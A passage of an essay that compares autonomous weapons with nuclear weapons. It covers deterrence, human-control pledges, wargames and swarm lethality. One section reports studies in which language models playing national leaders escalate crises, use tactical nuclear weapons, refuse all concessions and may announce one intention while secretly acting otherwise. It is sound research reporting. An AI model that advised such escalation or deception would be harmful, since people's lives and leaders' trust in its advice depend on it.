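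The crews rehearse these steps constantly, so that turning the key becomes routine. Requiring two officers mainly prevents an unauthorized launch. It does much less to help an officer stop a launch the president has ordered. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of the system, explained that five crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles and that any two of them can launch all 50, so three crews could refuse without preventing the launch. When Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing, the Chinese leadership had to find another general, but the missile force was designed with replacements already in place.

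The Air Force discouraged its officers from questioning launch orders. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, a decorated helicopter pilot from the Vietnam War, was training as a launch officer when he asked how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. Many people were worried at the time by President Richard Nixon's behavior during the Watergate scandal. The Air Force took Hering off the course, decided that he did not need to know, and discharged him. He said that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He was prepared to launch if the order was lawful.

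The Air Force argued that a launch officer in a bunker cannot investigate the president's reasons in five minutes, and that an enemy who expected American crews to hesitate might be more willing to attack. Deterrence depends on obedience, or at least on the enemy's belief in it. But critics fear the same obedience in robots, which means the military has spent decades trying to make people in nuclear forces act as machines would.

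Officers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, so Inverse's *How to Stop Nuclear War With a Butcher Knife and Human Sacrifice* goes too far when it concludes that no brave general would come to the rescue if a president ordered a nuclear attack. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the American nuclear forces, told senators that he would have questioned an order he thought illegal, but that he did not know exactly what would have happened next. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from Nixon, though he had no clear legal power to stop one. So a refusal is possible, but it would have to come from a few senior people within minutes, and the law gives them no veto.

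### Fisher's volunteer

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and expert on negotiation, suggested a way to restore the president's own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Galchen (2025) notes in *Why Don’t We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?* that Fisher had been a pilot in the Second World War and later advised both sides in the Iran hostage crisis. In a 1981 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he proposed that surgeons place the launch codes in a capsule beside the heart of a young volunteer, who would go everywhere with the president and carry a heavy butcher knife. To get the codes and kill tens of millions of people, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands.

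Fisher was worried about the language of nuclear planning. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2015), he imagined the president approving "SIOP Plan One" (the SIOP was the American nuclear war plan of the time) in a meeting where nobody mentioned death. He wanted the president to look at someone and realize "what an innocent death is".

Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were horrified. They told him that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment, and that he "might never push the button". Fisher evidently thought this reply supported his case. If a president could order millions of deaths but could not kill one man, either having to kill the man distorted his judgment or the usual procedure had distorted it by keeping the victims out of sight.

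Fisher's friends had a point about deterrence. A Soviet leader who knew about the volunteer might have doubted that any president would retaliate, and that doubt could have made an attack more likely. Having to kill the volunteer would also have been a poor test of whether a strike was right, because a ruthless president might do it easily and a gentle one might refuse even if a limited strike would have saved more lives than it took. Nobody has tried the idea, and Fisher almost certainly didn't expect anyone to.

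Still, the essay shows that nuclear weapons have much in common with the robots critics fear. Neither a person who launches an autonomous weapon nor a president who orders a nuclear strike by reading codes from a card sees the people killed. The ladybug experiments suggest that such distance makes killing easier, and no weapon puts more distance between the decision-maker and the victims than an intercontinental missile.

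### Perimeter and the British letters

Deterrence could also fail if an attacker hoped to kill the leaders before they could order retaliation. To counter this threat, the Soviet Union put Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, into service in the 1980s. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe it as a semi-automatic system for guaranteeing a counterattack. Its sensors monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected an attack and communications with the leadership were cut off, authority to launch passed automatically to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could then fire rockets to fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

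Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but kept the officers. It is hard to know how much of a moral check the officers provided. They could have refused, but they would have decided in a sealed bunker, believing most of the people they knew were dead.

Perimeter may also have made Soviet leaders more patient. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, argued that a leader who trusts his forces to retaliate after his death does not have to launch at the first doubtful warning. Automation might therefore have reduced the danger by giving people more time to discover a mistake. But Moscow kept the system secret, so it could not deter an enemy who had not heard of it. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own version. Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried that a government might build an automatic system for blackmail, since their surveys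 suggest that people find a computer's nuclear threat more believable than a leader's.

Each new British prime minister decides in advance whether the country's nuclear submarines should retaliate if an attack destroys the government. The prime minister puts the order in a letter to the submarines' commanders, who may open it only if that happens. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letter unread. Denis Healey, a former defense minister whom the government had chosen as a stand-in for the prime minister in the 1960s, said decades later that he would not have retaliated, because most of the victims would have been innocent civilians.

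That is a moral refusal, and a clearer one than Arkhipov's or Petrov's. It also shows why deterrence and conscience can conflict. Once the missiles have landed, retaliation protects nobody and kills millions, so a decent person may well decide against it. But the threat of retaliation would fail if the enemy knew beforehand that British leaders felt this way, so Healey could have spared those millions only by keeping his intentions secret.

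### Deterring an attack by robots

Fear has restrained nuclear weapons at least as much as conscience has, so it matters whether fear would also restrain governments that use robots. To deter an attack, a country must be able to identify the attacker and convince it that the harm from retaliation would outweigh its gains. This is fairly easy with a nuclear missile, because satellites detect where it was launched and the damage would be so great that the victim would have little reason to hold back.

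Drone attacks can be much harder to trace. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil plants and temporarily halved the country's oil production. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility, the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, and Iran denied it. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia responded with a military strike. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia said it had not meant to attack any target there. A government can use such doubt to limit its response, and an attacker who expects this has less to fear. If the weapons have no radio link to an operator, investigators have one less way to trace them.

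Drone attacks can also be too small to justify a nuclear response. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack airfields that housed bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and its published doctrine allows nuclear use if an attack threatens its ability to retaliate. But it responded with conventional missiles and drones. An attacker can repeat such strikes for years, and a threat to destroy its cities over any one of them would not be believable.

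Launching a nuclear missile does not endanger its crew, but fear of retaliation still restrains leaders. A country that sends robots abroad has the same reason for fear, because its cities, factories and leaders are still at home. Critics add that robots let a country attack without losing soldiers, but this probably matters more for domestic politics than for deterrence.

Deterrence is therefore likely to be weakest against attacks that are small, deniable and frequent. It should work better against a government planning to kill hundreds of thousands of people with a swarm, because the victim would investigate very hard and might have nuclear weapons or powerful allies. But if swarms become cheap enough for terrorists with no territory to lose, as Russell and Dawes fear, neither the nuclear taboo nor the threat of retaliation offers much protection.

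Alan Wagner, an engineer who works on the ethics of robotics, suggested in an interview for *Can we justify the rise in military robots?* (Robert, 2021) that robotic weapons might encourage restraint, much as nuclear bombs do, if they were precise enough to reach heads of state and other decision makers. The idea has some moral appeal because it would threaten the few people who decided to attack, instead of the millions nuclear deterrence threatens who had no say in that decision. The threat might also be easier to believe, since carrying it out would not require a massacre.

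But a leader who thinks a drone could kill him at any moment may not become more careful. He might hide, strike first, or let subordinates launch nuclear weapons if he dies, as the Soviet Union did with its Perimeter system. The threat of assassination has also failed to deter some leaders. Israel killed the head of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, in 1992. His successor, Hassan Nasrallah, knew the risk and still fought Israel for 32 years, until an air strike killed him too. This example is not conclusive, because militant leaders may accept death more readily than presidents do. Nuclear weapons also deter because there is no good defense against them, whereas armies are already learning to jam, net and shoot down drones.

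Wagner also asks whether a country beaten by robots would accept its defeat, a question deterrence theory tends to leave out. If the country's people felt they had not really lost to anyone, the peace might be short.

### Promises of human control

Governments have gone further in promising human control over nuclear weapons than over any others. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each said that people would remain involved in nuclear decisions. On November 16, 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp had argued for such a statement, and their *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) calls it a valuable first step but says much work remains.

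Petrov judged whether a warning was real, but he did not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A government could hand his job to software and still keep the American and Chinese promise, which covers only that decision. The French and British policy covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which should include his.

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a nonbinding resolution that notes both statements. The assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, and urged nuclear powers to publish policies that rule out autonomous decisions to launch. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* reports that 118 countries voted for the resolution, nine voted against and 44 abstained. No nuclear power supported it. The United States, Russia,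 Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command. Russia said that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first, and Pakistan complained that the resolution did not cover risks outside the command systems. The votes do not mean that the nuclear powers want computers to launch their missiles. Several of them had promised human control on their own terms before voting against other countries' demand for it, so they seem to object more to outside supervision than to the principle of human control.

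The wider system of nuclear agreements has meanwhile weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026. In May, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in deadlock over Iran, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026).

Meanwhile, military use of AI is growing. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of the American nuclear forces, who said in March that AI was "now integral" to their mission because it helped them interpret large amounts of data. Kimball fears that the speed of such systems will weaken human oversight of both the final decision and the plans behind it. Scharre and Depp are less worried about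 the pace and think the Pentagon is clearly giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work.

President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. They met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is vaguer than the 2024 promise but broader, because it is not limited to nuclear weapons. It probably doesn't cover a single drone strike, and a general could satisfy it by approving an invasion by a million autonomous weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military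 AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear powers boycotted the conference. Even if they accepted the demand, it would protect people mainly from a computer's mistakes, because a president could still order a nuclear attack on his own authority, through crews who have trained for years not to question him.

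## Wargames and simulations of escalation

A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons would not prevent a nuclear war that began with conventionally armed robots. Two countries' autonomous weapons might start fighting by mistake, and the fighting might spread until a president had reason to consider a nuclear strike. This has never happened, so researchers study it with wargames, in which people, or more recently AI models, play the governments in an invented crisis.

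### How a clash between machines could grow

Suppose two hostile countries patrol the same strait with autonomous drones programmed to fire on anything that seems about to attack. One drone switches on its targeting radar to get a better look at a boat. A drone from the other country treats the radar signal as the start of an attack and shoots the first drone down. Other drones respond to the shot, and within minutes dozens are fighting, although neither country wanted a fight and neither country's firing rule looked reckless on its own.

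Two booksellers on Amazon produced a harmless example of this in 2011. The first seller's software priced a textbook about flies at 0.998 times the second seller's price, while the second seller's software charged 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 percent, until a copy cost more than $23 million.

A human pilot over the strait could avoid the fight by turning away or calling on the radio, and the other pilot would probably understand. A drone may not recognize a gesture that nobody trained it to look for. If a drone turns away, the people watching cannot tell whether it is backing off, malfunctioning or moving to a better firing position.

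Leaders would then have little time and poor information. A president might learn that the enemy had destroyed 30 drones before anyone knew which side fired first. Chinese scholars call the point where combat outruns human control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call such fighting "hyperwar", according to CNAS (2021). The think tank warns that people might lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war.

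The fighting could spread to nuclear forces if the drones bombed a radar or command center that served both conventional and nuclear weapons. The country that lost it might fear that a nuclear attack was coming and put its missiles on alert. Its enemy would see the alert and might do the same.

For the drones over the strait, the lack of time and doubt matters more than the lack of mercy. They might not kill anyone in the first few minutes, so compassion would make little difference. A machine without compassion would avoid this kind of escalation if it waited for orders. Even a compassionate gunner might not avoid it with half a second to react, whereas Petrov had several minutes to doubt his computers.

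### Flash crashes and flash wars

In *Army of None*, Scharre compares this danger to a stock-market flash crash and calls it a "flash war". On May 6, 2010, American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Regulators found that a large automated sale had come when traders were already nervous, and that high-speed trading programs had made the fall worse. An exchange in Chicago then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Prices stopped falling, and the market recovered most of its losses within half an hour.

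Even a short pause can help, but somebody has to be able to impose it. A country could program its weapons to stop after the first shots and wait for orders, but it would fear that the enemy's weapons would keep firing. The two countries could agree on a pause in advance, but each would have to trust software that the other kept secret.

In other ways, the comparison with trading programs exaggerates the danger. These programs react to the same prices within milliseconds and can place another order at almost no cost. A drone has to fly to its target, and many drones can attack only once. A clash between aircraft might last for hours, which could give leaders time to step in, and it would end when one side ran out of aircraft. The comparison fits cyberattacks and missile defense better. According to a 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, defenders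 in these fields have to let machines respond because people are too slow.

### RAND's game of thinking machines

The American research organization RAND ran a wargame about military robots for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. It set China against the United States and its allies, including Japan and South Korea, in a future conflict in East Asia. Both sides had many autonomous systems. China left many decisions to AI but still had crews aboard many of its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan kept people in charge and sent mostly uncrewed machines to the front.

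In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the wargame, China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from an AI system that advised its commanders. The United States and Japan then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defenses on full autonomy. China watched the exercises but took no other action.

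Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and retreated. China then declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

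RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. The Americans could not interpret a blockade that software had planned, and the Chinese players may have thought that sinking an empty ship was a safe way to apply pressure. The allies apparently had time to think before they attacked the submarine, so that step was a human decision, though nobody had wanted the crisis to reach that point.

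According to the foundation's account, RAND considers escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can stop to think and the loss of a machine matters less than the loss of a person. The opposite arrangement, where software makes decisions that put human crews at risk, is the most dangerous. However, the allies' safer arrangement let China decide when to escalate, so a general who studied this game might well conclude that the more cautious side loses.

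RAND also found that crewed forces may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones. An enemy knows that killing soldiers is likely to start a war, but it might hope to get away with destroying a few robots. Some players tried to show resolve by switching their weapons to more autonomous settings, much as a driver in Schelling's game of chicken throws out the steering wheel to show that he can't swerve.

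CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations from early 2023 that randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy, and they generally combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools regardless. These games tested how people react to a rival that uses AI, so they do not rule out a clash that starts before people can react.

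### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg tested whether people respond more calmly when they lose a machine than when they lose a crew. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams. The teams played American planners helping a fictional ally in a border dispute with its neighbor. The neighbor had just shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane with a missile, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed aircraft and that all four people aboard had died.

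All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes. The four that lost a drone recommended none, preferring diplomatic protests, a show of force or fighter escorts for later flights. Seven teams is a small sample, but if the type of plane had made no difference and three teams had wanted strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is one in 35.

The drone teams joked about the loss. "Where do you bury the survivors?" one officer asked. He later said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." After the loss of a crew, an army colonel said that the gloves were off, and two of the three teams wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Anger was part of the reason, but the players spent more time discussing how to prevent another attack and how to avoid looking weak.

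Human feeling therefore made these crises worse in one respect, because the players who wanted to bring home the dead were following their consciences and risking a larger war. But people also showed restraint. The crewed-aircraft teams chose targets that would limit Katunian deaths. On one of these teams, an officer argued against using any weapons yet, while another wanted to bomb a whole company of missile launchers, and the team settled on one launcher.

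In a survey experiment on 158 American military officers, Lin-Greenberg again found that officers responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Real governments have acted similarly. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

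Removing people can thus make a crisis more likely to begin but less likely to escalate, as the 2016 survey about a territorial dispute also suggested. Players in another of Lin-Greenberg's games shot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft. But wars would still become rarer if drones doubled the number of incidents and made each one a third as likely to cause a war.

Restraint may not last if the losses continue. Lin-Greenberg expects a country to respond more strongly once it has lost enough drones to weaken its forces, and countries with smaller fleets would reach that point sooner. In RAND's game, the attacks on an empty ship and uncrewed aircraft ended with the sinking of a crewed submarine.

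These experiments also varied only whether the *victim* of an attack had a crew. If an autonomous weapon killed a pilot, the pilot's country would probably be as angry as if a person had fired. The attacker could blame a software error and offer compensation, which might help both governments avoid escalation, but the other side might not believe the explanation.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

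Militaries have begun to use language models for analysis and planning, so a model's advice could reach a leader during a crisis. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that AI advisers would be "fundamentally destabilizing" if they replaced human empathy and intuition. But language models learn from human writing, which includes 80 years of horror at nuclear war, so they might have picked up some of the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

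The first results were discouraging. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models that are now long out of date in charge of invented countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Another early project gave the same crisis between the United States and China to language models and to human experts on national security. The game had no nuclear options. The models' choices overlapped considerably with the experts' but could be more aggressive. How aggressive they were depended on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or just state what a team would do. The simulated players hardly engaged with one another, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's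 background or preferences. Such a simulation would therefore fail to represent someone like the officer on Lin-Greenberg's team who argued against using weapons.

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran much longer games for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the rival's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

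At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a full nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

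The percentages are the share of games in which each model went at least that far. All-out war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. Payne had included a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, without telling the opponent that it was an accident. In one game GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule changed that order to all-out war. This was inadvertent escalation, though the limited strikes had already made the situation extremely dangerous.

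The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from minor ones to complete surrender, but none ever chose any of them. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its violence only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

Payne had no human players to compare with the models, and the best comparison may be the games that senior American officials played during the Cold War. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified records of these games and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers whether the human taboo is weaker than it looks and has held only because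 no leader has faced enough pressure to break it.

### Instructions, language and luck

Much of the models' aggression may come from the design of the games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe three versions of a border crisis in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, the two countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave one country additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found a peaceful way out. In the third, they told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

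League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say which difference from Payne's games mattered most. But some of Payne's scenarios also pushed the models toward aggression. In one, the model playing a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line as a reason to act.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested more directly for scruples. Nine models advised a country on the last move of what the instructions called an academic game. The country could destroy an opponent that had no nuclear weapons, so launching guaranteed victory. The instructions mentioned no civilians and said that the country's leaders expected to win. In one version, the country was certain to win even without launching. Four of the models, including GPT-5.2, still recommended launching every time when the instructions were in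 English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40 percent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

In Japanese, Sonnet never launched in that version, and Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate fell from 53 to 13 percent. Sonnet often mentioned the moral cost or the lives at stake, unprompted. It did so less often in English, where it launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which it used moral language and 11 of the 17 in which it didn't. Touchent does not claim that the moral language caused Sonnet to launch less often.

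The result suggests that a machine can produce something that works like a scruple, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that robots remove conscience from war. But few people would want a city's safety to depend on the language of a prompt. People have a milder version of the same weakness. Albert Costa and colleagues found in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014) that people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they consider the problem in a foreign language.

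Jensen and colleagues ran by far the largest test, with 380,560 answers from eight models to questions about real countries. When asked about crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Nearly all of these were threats, and even Gemini, which recommended strikes most often, did so only 1.9 percent of the time. When a model was asked the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

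These rates are much lower than Payne's, partly because his models had many more chances to launch a nuclear strike. An average game involved about 30 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of a nuclear strike, nearly half of 30-decision games would include at least one.

None of these percentages is the probability of nuclear war in a real crisis. Running a game a thousand times gives a precise measure of how one model behaves under one set of rules, but it does not reveal whether those rules are biased toward war. Human wargames have a related problem, because players are there to play and may take risks they would avoid if anyone could die. Games can still reveal ways for a crisis to go wrong that planners had not considered, such as a blockade too small for anyone to understand.

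### From conventional robots to nuclear war

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) distinguish two ways a country can escalate without meaning to. A weapon may malfunction and attack something it should not, or a commander may order an attack without knowing that the enemy considers the target off limits. Autonomous weapons could cause the first kind of mistake directly. They could also make the second more likely, since a commander who does not choose each target may not realize what the weapons are about to hit.

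Robots could also make nuclear war more likely without any mistake. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find. If a country came to believe that autonomous vessels could follow its submarines, it might fear losing them all at the start of a war. It could respond by preparing to launch earlier or by giving computers more control over retaliation, even if the technology did not work. Horowitz and colleagues caution that destroying a whole nuclear force would require tracking its submarines and missiles long enough to hit them, which remains very difficult.

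A country that expects to lose a conventional war against robots may also rely more heavily on its nuclear weapons. Countries facing stronger conventional forces have done this before. During the Cold War, NATO expected Soviet tanks to outnumber its own and planned to use nuclear weapons if they broke through. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had the weaker army, and in 1993 it dropped the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

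By the same reasoning, autonomous weapons could sometimes reduce reliance on nuclear ones. If a small country could stop an invasion with cheap drones, it would have less need for nuclear weapons of its own or for an ally's promise to use theirs. Much would depend on whether the drones were better at defending territory or at taking it.

Horowitz and colleagues think automation could also help nuclear forces by making them more reliable, processing warnings faster and giving leaders more time to decide. But an officer who has watched a system work correctly for years may stop questioning it, as the Patriot crews in Iraq did.

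They are more worried about putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or vessels, which could be hacked or go out of control. A government might still want uncrewed craft because they could patrol for longer than crewed ones, or because it feared a coup and wanted only a few trusted people to control its nuclear weapons. Using them would remove the officers who might refuse an order to use the weapons.

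## How many people each weapon could kill

The claim that robots are more dangerous than nuclear weapons could mean that the worst robot attack would kill more people than the worst nuclear war. It could also mean that robots would kill more people in an average year, with each possible disaster weighted by its probability, or that many more governments, armed groups and individuals could get robots. A weapon can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. Anyone can buy a kitchen knife, and knives kill many thousands of people every year, whereas nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But few people would call knives more dangerous, because no knife attack could destroy a country.

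### Russell's argument from scale

Russell considers autonomous weapons more dangerous than nuclear ones because, if no weapon needs an operator, a few people can launch as many as they can afford. He told the House of Lords that tens of thousands of small armed drones, or conceivably millions, could be as lethal as a hydrogen bomb and yet spread the way rifles do (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He estimated that about 100 million AK-47s are outside government hands, and imagined that a small autonomous weapon might cost as little as a landmine.

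He also thinks a government or group planning mass murder would find autonomous weapons more useful than nuclear ones. A nuclear bomb kills everyone within range and contaminates the land. Autonomous weapons could select victims by ethnicity, sex or age and leave the city standing, so a government that wanted the territory would have one less reason not to use them.

The comparison with a hydrogen bomb assumes that most of the weapons would reach a victim. This is a guess, because nobody has launched an attack close to that size.

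Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst who specializes in drones and weapons of mass destruction, studied drone swarms for a US Air Force research center. A swarm is a group of drones that communicate and adjust their behavior to one another. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), he argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms belong in the same legal category as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One reason he gives is that an attacker could add enough drones to pass any threshold of deaths. Another is that nobody could supervise so many drones at once, so the swarm would have to tell civilians from soldiers by itself, which he thinks it could not do reliably.

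Larger swarms also make more mistakes. In the Future of Life Institute's 2021 podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*, Kallenborn points out that even a very small error rate matters with 10,000 drones. If 1 percent of them attacked the wrong person, 100 people would die by mistake. A drone that misidentified something could also pass the mistake on to all the others.

But a weapon of mass destruction need not be nearly as deadly as a hydrogen bomb. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, the summary of a talk by Kallenborn, compares swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons, and possibly the smallest nuclear weapons. In a later article, Kallenborn conceded that swarms are unlikely to do as much harm as most major nuclear weapons. Kallenborn is one of the main advocates of treating swarms as weapons of mass destruction, but does not share Russell's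 view of how deadly they could be.

### Doubts about swarms

Much of this dispute began with *Slaughterbots*, the 2017 film that Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, in which terrorists get hold of tiny autonomous drones and kill people around the world. In an op-ed excerpted by CNAS (2017), Paul Scharre called it "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed but doubted four other assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes:

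- Governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There will be no effective defense against them.
- Governments will be unable to keep them from terrorists.
- Terrorists will be able to launch large, coordinated attacks.

Governments now build small armed drones in huge numbers for the war in Ukraine, so mass production no longer seems far-fetched. But these drones are meant for fighting an army, and most still have operators. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, acknowledges that true swarms have not appeared on the Ukrainian battlefield but warns against concluding that they have no value.

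The war offers evidence both for and against the effectiveness of defenses. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, an essay that takes the threat very seriously, attributes 80 percent of casualties in the war to drones, but acknowledges that the drones causing them are the few that get past jamming, nets, guns and interceptors. A defense can therefore stop most drones and still let through enough to kill many people. Autonomy would defeat some of the jamming, but armies would presumably respond with other defenses. The Cipher Brief quotes an analyst who calls this a "cat-and-mouse game" and expects neither side to gain a lasting advantage.

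A city at peace would be much less prepared for a drone attack than an army. But small drones cannot fly far or for long, and people could go indoors once they learned of an attack, so the first thousand drones would probably kill more people than the next thousand. The victims of a nuclear explosion have no such chance to take shelter. If swarms became common, governments could also prepare for them, perhaps by hanging nets everywhere, as Kallenborn suggests in an article for the Modern War Institute.

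Terrorists would also have trouble assembling a very large attack. *Swarming Terror* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) says they could easily acquire many drones but would have considerable difficulty using them together. *Swarming Drones* (Kallenborn) adds that swarms need a strong industrial base to sustain them.

Russell conceded much of this when he told the Lords that the Islamic State could not have set up a factory to make millions of autonomous weapons. It could convert civilian drones, as it did, but he said that at that smaller scale human pilots would work better than autonomous control for the foreseeable future. He fears that governments will let companies mass-produce autonomous weapons, which will then reach terrorists through the arms trade, as landmines did. He therefore wants to ban the manufacture of the hardware, since he considers the spread of the software inevitable.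 This makes his argument more plausible, but it also means that a few people could launch a million weapons only after an industry had built them.

In a reply excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre later wrote that people who agree about the technology can still disagree about how governments and societies will react to it. That seems right, because an engineer can estimate what a swarm could do but not whether a government would build one or let it be stolen.

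Drones are easier to get than nuclear weapons. Kallenborn cites a count of 95 countries with military drones, compared with nine that have nuclear weapons, and the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point warns that violent groups can already use cheap drones to make precise strikes. Most of these drones are not autonomous, but autonomous ones could spread in the same way. Wide availability makes attacks more likely, but it doesn't make any single attack as deadly as a nuclear war.

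### Deaths in a nuclear war

A nuclear war could kill most of its victims through hunger. According to the theory of nuclear winter, bombs dropped on cities would start enormous fires that could lift soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, temperatures would fall, and crops would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

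Lili Xia and colleagues made the best-known recent estimates in 2022, using models of climate, crops and fisheries. Three of their scenarios show the range:

| War | Weapons used on cities | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
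| Russia against the United States and its allies | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. Xia's team calculated that even after the largest war between India and Pakistan, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world. Nobody expects such equal sharing, but the estimate of 2.5 billion deaths depends partly on what survivors would do with the available food.

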